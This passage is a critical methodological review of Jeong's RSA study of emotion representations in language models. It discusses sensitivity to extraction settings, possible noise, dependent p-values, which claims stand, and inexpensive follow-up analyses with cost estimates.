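The study's comparison of extraction methods shows the value of testing more than one model. Jeong extracted emotion vectors from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and used RSA to compare the results within each model.

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings of the story-writing method | 0.02 | 0.03 |
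| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 0.22 | 0.53 |

With 20 emotions, shuffled scores would have a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.12. A researcher who tested only Mistral, which scored 0.09, would have concluded that reading and writing produce unrelated arrangements, while one who tested only Llama, which scored 0.36, would have found a moderate similarity. The difference between the two scores still needs a confidence interval, because each score depends on a small set of texts.

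Changing the eight settings together left almost no agreement in either model. The settings included the number of stories, the token position, the layer and the choice of baseline. The finding that such details can matter this much is important, and the second model makes it more convincing. But Jeong describes the conditions inconsistently. The text treats the first condition in the second row as identical to the 8-bit condition in the third, which would give the two rows the same numbers, but a figure caption calls it a 16-bit condition.

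Noise could also explain the near-zero scores. One of the two configurations seems to have used a single randomly generated story per emotion. The other used 50 stories from five templates, but the model always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a template would normally produce the same story, leaving about five different stories. Jeong could check for noise by running each configuration again with new stories and measuring how closely the results match the first run.

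The companion study has a similar problem. Jeong reports that writing stories separates emotions better than reading passages, with p = 0.007. The test compared ten values with three, and 0.007 is the lowest p-value possible for groups of those sizes. Each value came from leaving out one story or passage, so the values share most of their data and are not independent.

### Which claims stand

| Claim | Verdict |
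|---|---|
| Five models from four developers arrange these passages' emotion categories more alike than chance | Stands |
| Instruction training changes this arrangement little in those five | Stands for these passages |
| Linear rescaling of an RDM cannot correct for anisotropy | Stands, by proof |
| The shared arrangement concerns emotions, beyond wording and the positive–negative contrast | Needs a test |
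| Gemma-3 base lacks the arrangement | Needs a test |
| Anisotropy falls with model size | Needs more sizes |
| Extraction settings can change the result completely | Needs a check for noise |
| Instruction training reorganises only immature representations | Design can't support it |
| Family identity persists across sizes | Design can't support it |
| Behavioural differences arise outside the emotion representation | Design can't support it |

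Jeong also suggests that the agreement between models would be unusually high even for repeated training runs of one model. Nothing in the study supports this, because it includes no runs that differ only in seed.

### The cheapest additions

Several additions need no new runs, because Jeong released the RDMs and the emotion vectors for every layer. The others need little compute, because the models only have to read short passages. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The twelve models together have about 44 billion parameters, so running 420 passages of 100 tokens through all of them takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. At 10 trillion operations per second, this would take just over six minutes, which is less time than loading the models.

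| Addition | What it would test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel tests on all 66 pairs, also shuffling positive and negative emotions separately | Chance, and agreement finer than positive versus negative | Minutes on a laptop |
| RSA at the same relative depth in every model | Dependence on the chosen layer | Minutes on a laptop |
| RDMs from word counts and word vectors | Similarity due to vocabulary | Seconds, once the vectors are downloaded |
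| Both Gemma-3 models in 32-bit format | Numerical errors | Minutes, with about 4 GB of memory for each model's weights |
| Twenty new passages per category, on the same twenty topics | Similarity due to particular passages | Under an hour on one large graphics card |
| Ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model | The similarity to expect between training runs | Minutes, plus downloads |
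| Three more developers' models | How far the result generalises | About an hour, mostly for downloads |

The new passages would also allow a bootstrap that resamples passages within each emotion. This avoids the problem of copies, because every emotion still appears once in the RDM. The bootstrap would underestimate the variance of each average by a third with three passages per emotion, but by only 5% with twenty. Hollowell used this method to measure how much a model's emotion similarities vary when the stories change. The cosine between two resampled similarity tables from the same model was at least 0.9976 in 95% of cases, while the cosine between different models was 0.9917 to 0.9964, so the differences between models were small but real.

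Writing new passages would take more time than running them, because someone has to check that each one conveys the intended emotion. They are still the most important addition, since reanalyzing the existing vectors can't show whether the same arrangement would appear with different passages.
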